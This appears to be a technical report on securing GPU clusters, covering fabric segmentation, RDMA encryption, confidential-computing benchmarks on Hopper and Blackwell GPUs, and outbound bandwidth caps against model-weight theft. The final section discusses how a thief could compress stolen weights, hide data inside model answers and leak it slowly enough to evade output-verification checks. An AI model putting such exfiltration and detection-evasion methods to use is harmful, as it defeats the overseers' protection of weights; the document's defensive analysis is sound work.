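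Encrypting traffic without dedicated hardware can greatly reduce throughput. Bångsbo and colleagues programmed a switch to encrypt RDMA traffic using its ordinary lookup tables. Each 16-byte block had to pass through the switch ten times, so a packet with 128 bytes of data needed 80 passes. Throughput peaked at 1.9 Gb/s, and the switch dropped 18% of 256-byte packets even at 0.03 Gb/s. The proof of concept used a simple mode of encryption that reveals when two blocks are identical.

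All these tests concern links or pairs of servers. It is hard to find independent measurements of encrypted collective operations between servers, or of any of these protocols on the 400 and 800 Gb/s cards in new clusters. The closest evidence is from a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that encrypting the exchanges between eight GPUs made most training steps 11 to 13% longer. An operator planning to encrypt a GPU fabric should test the encryption with its own jobs, on the full number of servers if possible.

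The test should also check that the traffic is encrypted. In a forum thread titled *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, a user reports that setting up IPsec encrypted ordinary traffic but not RDMA traffic. A reply mentions a driver bug that has since been fixed, but doesn't confirm that it was the cause. In another thread, *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, a user reports that RDMA fell below 10% of full speed after they turned on hardware encryption, and that a third machine monitoring the link still captured unencrypted packets. Because the encryption wasn't working properly, that figure can't be used to estimate how much working encryption slows RDMA.

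### Placement limits and stalled jobs

Segmentation can waste capacity even if it doesn't slow any packet. If a job has to stay inside one zone, the zones act as separate pools, and capacity can sit idle as it does with dedicated hardware. In a cluster with eight zones and 100 free GPUs in each, a job that needs 128 GPUs can't start.

Creating a zone for each job avoids most of this loss. In the Slingshot system, software creates a virtual network when a job starts and removes it when the job ends, so the job can run on any free servers. But starting a job then depends on more software, and the job can't start if the service that assigns network numbers is down or has none left. Watson and colleagues found that finished jobs kept their numbers until someone deleted the job records, which gradually used up the supply. They fixed this by deleting old records automatically.

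Encryption can also restrict where jobs run. In Inavolu and Hasan's system, each server reports whether it supports encrypted RDMA, and the scheduler places jobs that need it only on those that do. This divides the cluster into two pools during a gradual hardware upgrade.

A wrong segmentation rule can stop a job that has already started, because one blocked connection leaves every GPU in an all-reduce waiting. If each server has a 0.1% chance of having an outdated rule, a job on 128 servers has a 12% chance (1 − 0.999^128) of including at least one such server. If the software times out after 10 minutes, a job on 1,024 GPUs loses about 170 GPU-hours each time, plus any work since its last checkpoint.

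Some blocked connections slow a job instead of stopping it. If NVIDIA's communication library can't find a usable RDMA device, it can fall back to ordinary network connections, and the job continues at a fraction of its normal speed. After every rule change, an operator should therefore monitor the speed of collective operations as well as whether jobs are running.

### Keeping the rules correct

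The work of maintaining rules depends on whether they refer to zones, pairs of GPUs or whole jobs. With ten zones there are 45 pairs to decide on, and with 100 zones there are 4,950. Listing every pair of GPUs in a 1,024-GPU job would take more than 500,000 entries, while a virtual network identifies the whole job with one number.

Labels reduce this work for ordinary traffic. Cisco's policies contain no network addresses, so staff don't have to edit them when a container moves. Lists of outside services need more attention. For example, Cisco's monitoring software can't reach a new supplier's service until someone adds it to the approved list.

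The same rule can also have opposite effects in different policy formats. Cisco blocks all incoming traffic by default with a Cilium policy containing a single empty rule, but in Kubernetes' own policy format that rule allows all incoming traffic. Copying the line into a Kubernetes policy would remove the protection without causing an error or slowdown.

An operator also has to test that forbidden connections fail, because testing that traffic gets through will not catch this mistake. These extra tests take time and are easy to skip. When Cisco published the case study, it had deployed its block-by-default policies but had not yet run such tests.

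The software that enforces the rules needs maintenance too. On Isambard-AI, isolation relied on modified drivers, a modified communication library and several separate services. One component was originally designed for agricultural sensors and had not been developed further for over a year. Jobs that used the fast network also had to run with extra privileges, which Watson and colleagues say undermines the isolation. The isolation did not measurably reduce bandwidth, so the main expense at that site was probably staff time.

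Removing access can be harder than granting it. Slingshot checks a program's right to use a virtual network only when it creates an endpoint. Changing that permission doesn't cut off a program that already has an endpoint, so the operator also has to stop the program or change the switch's settings. Friese and colleagues' system waits 30 seconds before reusing a network number, to avoid connecting a new job to anything left over from an old one.

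### Treating the GPU fabric as one zone

Many clusters have separate networks for storage, management and outside access. An operator can put detailed rules and firewalls on those networks and leave the GPU fabric undivided. Collective operations then run at full speed, and the operator still checks most of the connections that an intruder would use to steal files or take over administrative systems.

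Slower storage usually has little effect on training. Suppose a job pauses every 30 minutes to write a 2-terabyte checkpoint at 100 gigabytes per second, which takes 20 seconds. If filtering cuts storage bandwidth by 10%, each pause grows by 2.2 seconds, or about 0.1% of the job's time. A 50% cut adds about 1.1%. Slower storage may matter more for inference servers that load models on demand, because users wait while the model loads.

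The weakness is that every server on the fabric can reach every other one by RDMA, out of sight of the host firewalls. The choices compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Likely effect on training speed | What an intruder on one GPU server can reach over the fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on the storage, management and access networks only | Almost none | All the other GPU servers |
| The same, plus a virtual network for each tenant or job | No measurable loss between pairs of servers; unmeasured for collective operations | Only servers in the same virtual network |
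| The same, plus encryption between servers | Small if the cards encrypt at full speed, large if they don't | The same servers, but tapped cables reveal no data |
| Inspecting firewalls inside the fabric | Severe for jobs that cross them | Only what the firewalls allow |

A single zone is reasonable when one tenant or one trusted group of users has the whole fabric. Cisco's laboratory system instead leaves its GPU-to-GPU network unused and sends everything over networks that its ordinary rules can control. It can do this because its largest language model fits on two GPUs in one server. This approach works for small models but not for training across many servers.

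Virtual networks enforced by the switches are the obvious next step where tenants who don't trust each other share a fabric, since the available tests showed no loss of bandwidth. They also suit a single developer who wants to keep experimental jobs away from the servers that hold its most valuable weights. Encryption is worth its greater overhead and complexity mainly when the operator worries about tapped cables or compromised switches, for example in a rented building or on links between sites.

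## Confidential computing on GPUs

Network encryption protects data on the cable, but the servers at both ends still hold it in readable form. An administrator who controls a server can normally copy a model's weights or a customer's prompts from its memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by keeping the work inside a protected environment and encrypting whatever leaves it. On a single server, it usually reduces the throughput of a well-configured service on recent GPUs by a few per cent. With unpatched software, the loss can be a third or more, and in one study, training on four older GPUs lost most of its speed. Training across several servers could also slow down a lot, but none of the studies below measured that.

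### The protected virtual machine

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's main processor encrypts with a key that the host's operating system never receives. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) onwards can join this protected environment, but they can't create one by themselves.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that data inside the GPU has to be unencrypted for the chip to work on it. A hardware firewall therefore blocks the host from reading the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. When they scanned an H100's registers from the host with the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 returned a value, and NVIDIA has not published what all of these registers do.

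A customer also needs evidence that the hardware is genuine and running the right software before sending it any secrets. Attestation provides this:

1. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a key derived from a secret built into the chip.
2. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature against a chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any of them are still valid.
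3. The software compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver.
4. If everything matches, the GPU can accept work. After a similar check on the processor, the customer can release the key that decrypts the model.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says attestation is typically a one-time step at startup. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré found that it took 2 to 6 seconds in a prototype that repeated it for every chat. Six seconds is trivial for a training job that runs for days, but would make a one-minute job take 10% longer. New virtual machines may also fail to start if they can't reach NVIDIA's services.

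Confidential computing does not stop the host from switching the machine off. Gu and colleagues found that the host can also read some of the metadata sent with encrypted commands, which reveals when certain operations happen. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, and the draft SL5 standard sets stricter requirements for accelerators.

### Three encrypted paths

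Three kinds of traffic leave the protected processor or GPU, and each needs its own protection:

- Copies between the CPU and the GPU cross the server's PCIe bus. The sender encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The receiver fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected memory.
- Commands tell the GPU which piece of work to run next. They also cross the PCIe bus, so the driver has to protect them and the GPU has to verify them before it starts.
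- Exchanges between GPUs in the same server travel over NVLink. Blackwell GPUs (such as the B200 and B300) encrypt this traffic. Hopper GPUs do not, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

A Hopper server with eight GPUs may therefore appear to lose less speed than a Blackwell server simply because it encrypts less.

### How the B200 study worked

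The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid published in June 2026. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, on one Intel server with eight B200s. Both runs used the same GPUs, disks and model files. The only differences were the GPU's confidential mode and a TDX virtual machine, so the results reflect the effects of both CPU and GPU protection.

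They restarted the server between runs because earlier programs can leave a GPU in a bad state. An early test without restarts showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses about 2%.

This paired design is much better than comparing two different servers, but all the results come from one machine. Most settings had only one run each way, and results varied randomly by about two percentage points. One setting showed a loss of 4.8% in one set of tests and 1.1% in another. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in showing that confidential computing causes little loss of performance, and they include no statement of interests.

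### Where one token loses time

A language model generates its answers in steps, each of which normally adds one token to every answer in the current batch. With confidential computing on, a step on the B200 server goes like this:

1. The CPU chooses the requests in the batch and copies any new inputs to the GPU. Encryption adds a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds to each small copy.
2. The CPU sends the GPU its commands. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual.
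3. The GPU does the calculations at almost full speed, because the data is unencrypted inside the chip.
4. If the model is split across several GPUs, they combine their partial results over NVLink. Encryption reduces the bandwidth and makes small messages take about four times as long.
5. The GPU copies the chosen token back to the CPU. Normally the CPU can prepare the next step during this copy, but with confidential computing on, unpatched software has to wait.
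6. The CPU turns the token into text and sends it to the user. Biderman and colleagues found that encrypting messages to and from users added only milliseconds.

Most of the lost time comes from sending commands, waiting for the token and exchanging data between GPUs, and each of these has a different best remedy.

### The cost of each command

Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A delay of 12 microseconds matters because a single step can involve hundreds of commands:

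**protected step time = unprotected step time + number of commands × extra time per command**

The test used a model with 9 billion parameters running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. With eight requests in the batch, throughput fell by about a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The average step therefore took 50% longer, rising from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. About 185 commands at 12 microseconds each would account for the 2.28-millisecond increase.

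Asad and Grunseid say vLLM sends 185 commands in each step, but they calculated that number by dividing the extra time by 12 microseconds. Counting the commands separately would have been a stronger test of the explanation.

Twelve microseconds is best treated as a minimum, as Asad and Grunseid advise. Their own synthetic test suggests that commands can take longer. It imitated a language model with about 181 commands per step, and the step grew from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds (2.41 times as long), or about 20 extra microseconds per command. In a virtual machine with all eight GPUs, starting a piece of work took about 31 microseconds.

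It is also unclear which part of the GPU causes the delay. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the encrypted channel to the chip's system processor. Gu and colleagues infer that ordinary programs' commands go through a separate security processor, but they couldn't confirm this because NVIDIA's software is closed. The cause doesn't change the measured delay, but it would affect how NVIDIA could reduce it.

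Programs can avoid most of the delay with a CUDA graph, which records a fixed sequence of commands so that the CPU can start them all with one command. With the whole synthetic step in one graph, the time rose only about 4%, from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

Real services gain less because they can't always put a whole step in one graph. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which is why the 9-billion-parameter model still lost a third of its throughput with graphs on. With graphs off, the model was far slower even without protection, at 246 tokens per second, and protection cut that to 127.

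Larger batches also reduce the loss, because the number of commands stays roughly the same while each step does more work. If a bigger batch took 15 milliseconds per step without protection, an extra 2.28 milliseconds would reduce throughput by 13% instead of 33%.

### Waiting for the token to come back

SGLang, another popular serving program, normally processes one step's tokens on the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. With confidential computing, the CPU has to wait for each encrypted copy to finish, so the GPU runs out of work.

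Unpatched SGLang, running an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200, lost about 35% of its throughput with 16 or 32 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64. At 64 requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and power use fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was idle more often.

The main patch moves the copy to a separate CPU thread so the rest of the program can continue. In one single-GPU test, it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed. In another test, a patched server running a 72-billion-parameter model with up to 32 requests at once performed between 0.2% better and 0.6% worse than without protection, which is within random variation.

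This second test is the basis for the claim that patches reduce the loss on one GPU to under 1%. But when Asad and Grunseid varied the lengths of the prompts and answers, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The 72-billion-parameter model also spends longer on each step than the 8-billion-parameter one, so its loss was probably smaller even before the patches. The patches clearly make a server much faster, but they may not keep the loss below 1% for every model.

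Some models lose little even without the patch. Asad and Grunseid tested a 120-billion-parameter model whose design prevents SGLang from overlapping steps in the usual way. It lost only 1.7 to 2.8%, because confidential computing had no overlap to disrupt.

As of June 2026, the patch was not yet standard in the main serving programs. An operator should check whether its software includes the patch before buying more GPUs to make up for lost throughput.

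### Serving a model on several GPUs

Patches can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. On four B200s, encryption cut the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%, depending on which part of the chip did the copying. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of about 16%. For exchanges in which every GPU sends different data to every other, it fell from 149 to 130 GB per second, a loss of about 13%. Asad and Grunseid's table gives both losses as 10%, which is inconsistent with these bandwidths.

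The effect on a service is usually smaller because GPUs spend only part of each step exchanging data. Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (6 billion of 229 billion). They ran 32 requests at once, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048 tokens, and repeated the test five times in each mode.

On eight GPUs, the median loss was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. On four GPUs it was 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each encrypted exchange. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so running two copies of the model on four GPUs each could nearly double the server's total throughput, with or without confidential computing. That gain would be far bigger than the gain from reducing the encryption overhead.

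Short answers lose much more:

| Length of answer | Throughput lost on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt (prefill), and the encrypted links slow that exchange. They exchange much less while generating each token, so the loss during prefill matters less as answers get longer. The last row comes from a single run, so the figure of about 3% from repeated tests is a better estimate. A service that classifies documents or returns brief answers should plan for a loss closer to the first row.

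Busier servers also lost slightly more. With 2,048-token answers, the loss was within random variation for up to eight simultaneous requests, then rose and levelled off at 5.4% with 64 and 128 requests.

The loss may also depend on how an operator divides a model among GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, GPUs share the work of each layer and have to combine their results for each one. In a test with the attention layers split this way on four GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with prompts of 32,000. In a test of a different model on eight GPUs, without splitting the attention layers, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts got longer.

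Asad and Grunseid conclude that operators should avoid tensor parallelism for long prompts. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tensor parallelism, because the tests used different models and numbers of GPUs. Both tests also used short answers of 256 tokens. With longer answers, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss at 32,000 tokens, even though it used tensor parallelism across eight GPUs.

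### Training on one server

Training loses more than most inference because GPUs have to exchange large amounts of data in every step. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's own models on all eight GPUs:

| Model and number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase in step time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 12% |
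| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 19% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 10% |

Asad and Grunseid's headline figure of 10 to 13% leaves out the FP8 result. FP8 stores numbers in 8 bits so that calculations can run faster, but exchanges between GPUs don't speed up as much, so they can take up a larger share of each training step. In this test FP8 was slightly slower than 16-bit training even without protection, so Asad and Grunseid had good reason to recommend 16-bit. A developer with well-tuned FP8 training may not want to give it up, and should measure the loss on its own model.

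Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. By the step-time formula for lost network capacity, a 16% loss of bandwidth would make a step 13% longer only if the exchanges took up about 70% of the step. That is a high share, so slower small messages or the loss of other NVLink features may also have contributed.

Earlier results on Hopper GPUs, the H100 generation, were far worse. Lee and colleagues found that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with confidential computing on, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Training software splits its gradients into many small exchanges, and each one had to be encrypted and checked separately. Grouping them into larger exchanges cut the slowdown for that version of GPT-2 to 3.03 times. Unlike Blackwell, Hopper has no hardware encryption for NVLink, so these figures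 shouldn't be used to predict losses on Blackwell.

### Loading and swapping models

Encrypted copies between the CPU and GPU are slow, but a service that keeps its model on the GPU rarely needs large ones. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a B200 received encrypted data at about 10 GB per second. In another, it received 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, loading 100 GB of weights takes 10 to 29 seconds instead of 2.

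More CPU threads don't help, since only about one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. With 16 threads, the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. Newer encryption software may help, and NVIDIA (2025) recommends OpenSSL 3.5 or later because it uses faster processor instructions.

The slow copies are a serious problem for operators who save hardware by swapping models on and off a GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one H100 that could hold only one at a time. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so confidential computing reduced it by about 31 to 41%. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the time spent encrypting and decrypting models during loading.

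With a 40-second deadline, the protected server answered 50% of requests on time and the unprotected one answered 70%. With an 80-second deadline, both answered more than 90% on time. Swapping models can therefore still work for jobs that aren't urgent, but Alibaba's large savings from sharing GPUs depended on switching models in under a second.

### Why published results differ

Most other tests used a single Hopper GPU. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported losses below 7% for most typical queries. The loss was close to zero for the largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, but that model generated only about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100 even without protection. A few extra milliseconds made little difference at that speed, and a faster set-up would probably have lost more.

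Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4 to 8% on H100s, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. But Biderman and colleagues found that losses increased significantly in batches of 32 or more requests. The simple formula for command delays doesn't account for that increase, so some other delay must have grown with the batch.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) reported higher figures in a newer test, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented an H100 from Google Cloud and reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. They divided each gap by the throughput with protection on instead of off, so the actual losses were 15.0% and 17.5%.

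The larger of their two models lost more, unlike in most other studies. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so its steps may be short enough for fixed delays to matter. It also reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests with protection on, and at about 40 without. Queues can grow suddenly near that limit. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without.

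NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on a Blackwell B300 server with patched software. In its headline, NVIDIA promises 98% of unprotected performance, but the loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings it tested. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5% with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, and by 1.0 to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. These results are broadly similar to Asad and Grunseid's, and both suggest that a patched Blackwell server usually loses a few per cent of its throughput.

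| Test | GPUs | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, one request at a time | 0 to 7% on the H100, 2 to 9% on the H200 |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language-model inference | 4 to 8% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | Models with 3 and 32 billion parameters | 22% and 0.3% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models taking turns | 31 to 41% |
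| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Model with 397 billion parameters | 1 to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, unpatched SGLang | One B200 | Model with 8 billion parameters | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched SGLang | Four or eight B200s | Model with 229 billion parameters, long answers | 1.5 to about 3% |

GPU age explains little of this variation. Small models tend to lose more because their steps are short. Unpatched software loses more because it waits for every token, and workloads that load models frequently lose more because loading uses the slowest encrypted path. An operator should look for a test that matches its software and workload, even if the GPU is different.

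Commercial interests may also affect which results companies publish. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Zhu and colleagues included staff of Phala Network and io.net, and io.net partly funded their work. But academic studies have not consistently found larger losses. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, found losses similar to Zhu's, and the near-zero loss for a 32-billion-parameter model came from Stanford.

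### Features that stop working

Turning on confidential computing disables several GPU features, and some of these losses won't appear in a single-server benchmark.

Developers lose their usual tools for finding slow code. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing, and its Nsight profiling tools can no longer trace GPU work. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that keeps the encryption on but restores the counters. Developers can use it on test machines, but a problem that appears only in production will be harder to diagnose. Technicians also see less, because the server's management controller can read only basic information about the GPU's health.

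CUDA events, the usual method of timing GPU work, become unreliable under confidential computing and can even return negative times. Some programs time several versions of a calculation and choose the fastest, so bad timings may lead them to choose a slow one, which slows down the service. NVIDIA's patches use a different clock on the GPU instead.

GPUs in a server also lose switch multicast, which lets one GPU send data to the NVLink switch once and have the switch copy it to several other GPUs. Software that relies on multicast has to use another method.

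The loss of sharing features may waste more capacity than encryption does. In late 2025, NVIDIA listed both MIG and MPS as unsupported with confidential computing. Without MIG, the 100 small tenants in the MIG example would need 100 GPUs instead of 15. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers require every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode. They also require a virtual machine that uses more than one GPU to have all of the server's GPUs, so a job that spans two GPUs takes up a whole server.

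Memory is a smaller concern. Confidential computing reserves 700 MB on a B200, about 0.4% of the usable memory. NVIDIA also warned that a bug in some versions of QEMU, the software that runs the virtual machines, required hosts to have twice as much memory as they could give to virtual machines. A newer version of QEMU fixes the bug.

### Training across servers without GPUDirect RDMA

The most important missing feature for large training runs is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory directly. Without it, data has to go from the GPU to the CPU's memory, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU, passing through the slow encrypted PCIe path at both ends. The virtual machine also has to encrypt the data again before sending it between servers, because the network card is outside the protected environment.

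Asad and Grunseid did not measure this, nor did the other studies. By a rough calculation, the loss could be severe. A 400 Gb/s network card can carry 50 GB per second, but the encrypted path to a B200 carried about 10 GB per second at best. If that path became the bottleneck, the GPUs would have a fifth of their normal network bandwidth. A job that normally spends 20% of each step waiting for the network would then take 80% longer per step.

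The real figure could be lower if the GPUs in each server combine their data before sending it, or higher if the extra copies compete for the CPU. The 11 to 13% slowdown on one server does not reliably predict the slowdown across several, so a developer should test several servers together before using confidential computing for a large training run.

Inference services that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another have the same problem, because they need to move large amounts of intermediate data between the servers quickly. Slow transfers could cancel out the benefit of separating the two stages.

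### What TDISP may restore

A newer standard, TDISP, could remove the need for bounce buffers. It lets a confidential virtual machine verify a device, such as a GPU or network card, then give it direct access to protected memory. Hardware encrypts the PCIe link between them, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each copy in software. Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected environment if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP.

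TDISP would not remove the overhead of encrypting NVLink. It is also unclear how much TDISP would speed up commands, since the GPU might still have to verify them.

Every component in the path has to support the standard, including the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and drivers, and any PCIe switch between them. Much of the hardware is ready. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support its version of the technology, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list Blackwell GPUs as capable of it with compatible processors and software.

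The software is further behind. Version 6.19 of the Linux kernel added link encryption for AMD processors but only the outline of TDISP support. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed code for the second of four planned phases, in which the virtual machine locks a device's settings and accepts the device. The third phase would replace the bounce buffers with direct access to protected memory. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that the necessary hardware and driver support was still unavailable on their system.

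Larger NVLink systems could avoid part of the problem by keeping more of the traffic between GPUs off the ordinary network. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as a single protected environment with nearly the speed of an unencrypted one. NVIDIA gives no measurements to support this, and a training run that needs more than one rack would still send data between racks.

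## Outbound bandwidth caps and isolated networks

If confidential computing, network rules and access limits fail, a thief may be able to read a model's weights. An outbound bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that copying them out takes months even for someone who controls every server inside. The cap has little effect on work that needs only a small amount of text from the model, but it can leave most of the GPUs idle when the text is the product. A draft standard for the highest security level combines a cap with a network that has no outside connections.

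### How low the cap has to be

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, give the basic argument: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Weights fill terabytes and an answer fills a few kilobytes, so an operator can choose a limit that lets answers out but makes theft very slow:

**cap = size of the weights ÷ time the theft must take**

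Suppose a model's weights fill 2 TB and the cap must make stealing them take a year. The cap is then 2 trillion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds, or about 63 kB per second. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so the cap allows roughly 16,000 tokens per second. The eight-GPU server in Asad and Grunseid's tests produced about 6,000 tokens per second, so three such servers would exceed the cap. This and the other caps below are worked examples, because no developer has published its real limit.

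If the GPUs could produce more than the cap lets through, the excess is lost:

**share of output lost = 1 − cap ÷ (bytes per token × tokens per second the GPUs could produce)**

With ten of these servers, the loss is 74%. Prompts don't count towards the cap because they travel inwards, but logs do. If 1,000 GPUs each sent out 1 kB of monitoring data per second, the total would be 16 times the cap, so most monitoring has to run inside the boundary. A 1 MB image takes 16 seconds to send out, so the cap allows about 5,500 a day.

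The result depends heavily on how long the theft has to take. An operator confident it can detect and stop a theft within 30 days could raise the cap to 772 kB per second, enough for 32 servers. But if the operator fails to detect the theft, the thief will have everything after a month.

The cap also has to apply to all copies of the weights combined. If ten sites each hold a copy and each has a cap of 63 kB per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 37 days. For the theft to still take a full year, the sites have to share one cap, which leaves each with about 6 kB per second.

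### Fitting more answers under the cap

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed compressing answers with a second, weaker model that the developer can afford to lose:

1. A server outside the boundary receives the user's prompt and passes it in.
2. The strong model writes an answer inside the boundary.
3. The weaker model predicts each token of that answer. Compression software records only the corrections to those predictions, so a token that the weaker model expected takes up almost no space.
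4. An identical copy of the weaker model outside the boundary rebuilds the text and sends it to the user.

Redwood Research hoped that compression might shrink a token to 0.1 bits. Rinberg and colleagues tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations and reduced the text to 9% of its size as uncompressed token numbers. A token number takes about 17 bits, so each token needed roughly 1.5 bits, 15 times Redwood Research's optimistic figure. They had to tune the weaker model to each topic to reach 9%, and without tuning they reduced the text to 18%.

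An operator can also send less text. Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, then compressed them to 3.9% of their original size. Compressing the full solutions only reduced them to 7.3%. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer, and sending combined results instead of raw ones.

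The table applies these methods to the cap of 63 kB per second. The compression ratios are measured, but the 80% share of reasoning text is invented.

| What leaves the boundary | Bytes sent per generated token | Tokens generated per second | Eight-GPU servers that fill the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4 | 16,000 | 2.6 |
| Plain text, with the 80% that is reasoning kept inside | 0.8 | 79,000 | 13 |
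| Losslessly compressed text | 0.19 | 340,000 | 57 |
| A short rewrite, compressed | 0.08 | 780,000 | 130 |
| Losslessly compressed text, with the 80% that is reasoning kept inside | 0.04 | 1,700,000 | 280 |

The server counts exclude the compression hardware. The weaker model has to process every token once inside and once outside, and the outside copy has to process them one at a time, much as if it were writing the answer. The two copies also have to calculate identical probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between machines can make a compressed message impossible to decode.

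Users may also see text appear in small bursts. Ten compressed tokens take about 2 bytes, but an ordinary internet packet has at least 40 bytes of headers. Redwood Research therefore suggests bundling the answers of many users, for example 128, and sending about ten tokens for each at a time.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far more restrictive arrangement, in which a small model outside the boundary sends the strong model ten yes/no questions and receives only ten bits in reply. Of the problems that the small model had failed and a stronger one could solve, the small model solved 23 to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones after this exchange. Ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for the strong model's full answer, and even these results probably overstate their benefit, because the strong model had the correct answers for reference and the small model often did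 about as well when it answered its own questions. On competition maths it did better that way, solving 11% of these problems instead of 7%.

### When the stolen data is smaller

The cap is based on the assumption that a thief needs all 2 TB. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika found that attackers could compress weights by up to 16 times with little loss of quality. At that ratio, the theft would take 23 days instead of a year. To make it take a year again, the cap would have to fall to about 4 kB per second, and one server sending plain text would need six times that. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still ranks upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

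A bandwidth cap protects small models less, even without compression. Stealing 100 GB of weights would take 18 days under the cap for the 2 TB model.

The cap does almost nothing to protect research ideas. A valuable algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. Transcripts are also small, and a rival can use them to train an imitation of the model, which is known as distillation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, Anthropic regards roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if they also improve the imitator's abilities. If each transcript had 10,000 tokens, the set would total 400 MB of plain text and pass through the cap in under two hours.

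In practice, though, a thief may not be able to use the whole cap. If real answers fill most of it, the thief has to hide stolen data inside them:

**time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ (cap × share of the cap the thief can use)**

A thief limited to a tenth of the cap would need ten years instead of one. An operator can make hiding data harder by checking whether the model would have produced each answer, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with a cap. The checks miss very slow leaks. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a service with 1,000 of the servers above would take 2.8 years to leak 2 TB, but less than a second to leak a short encryption key.

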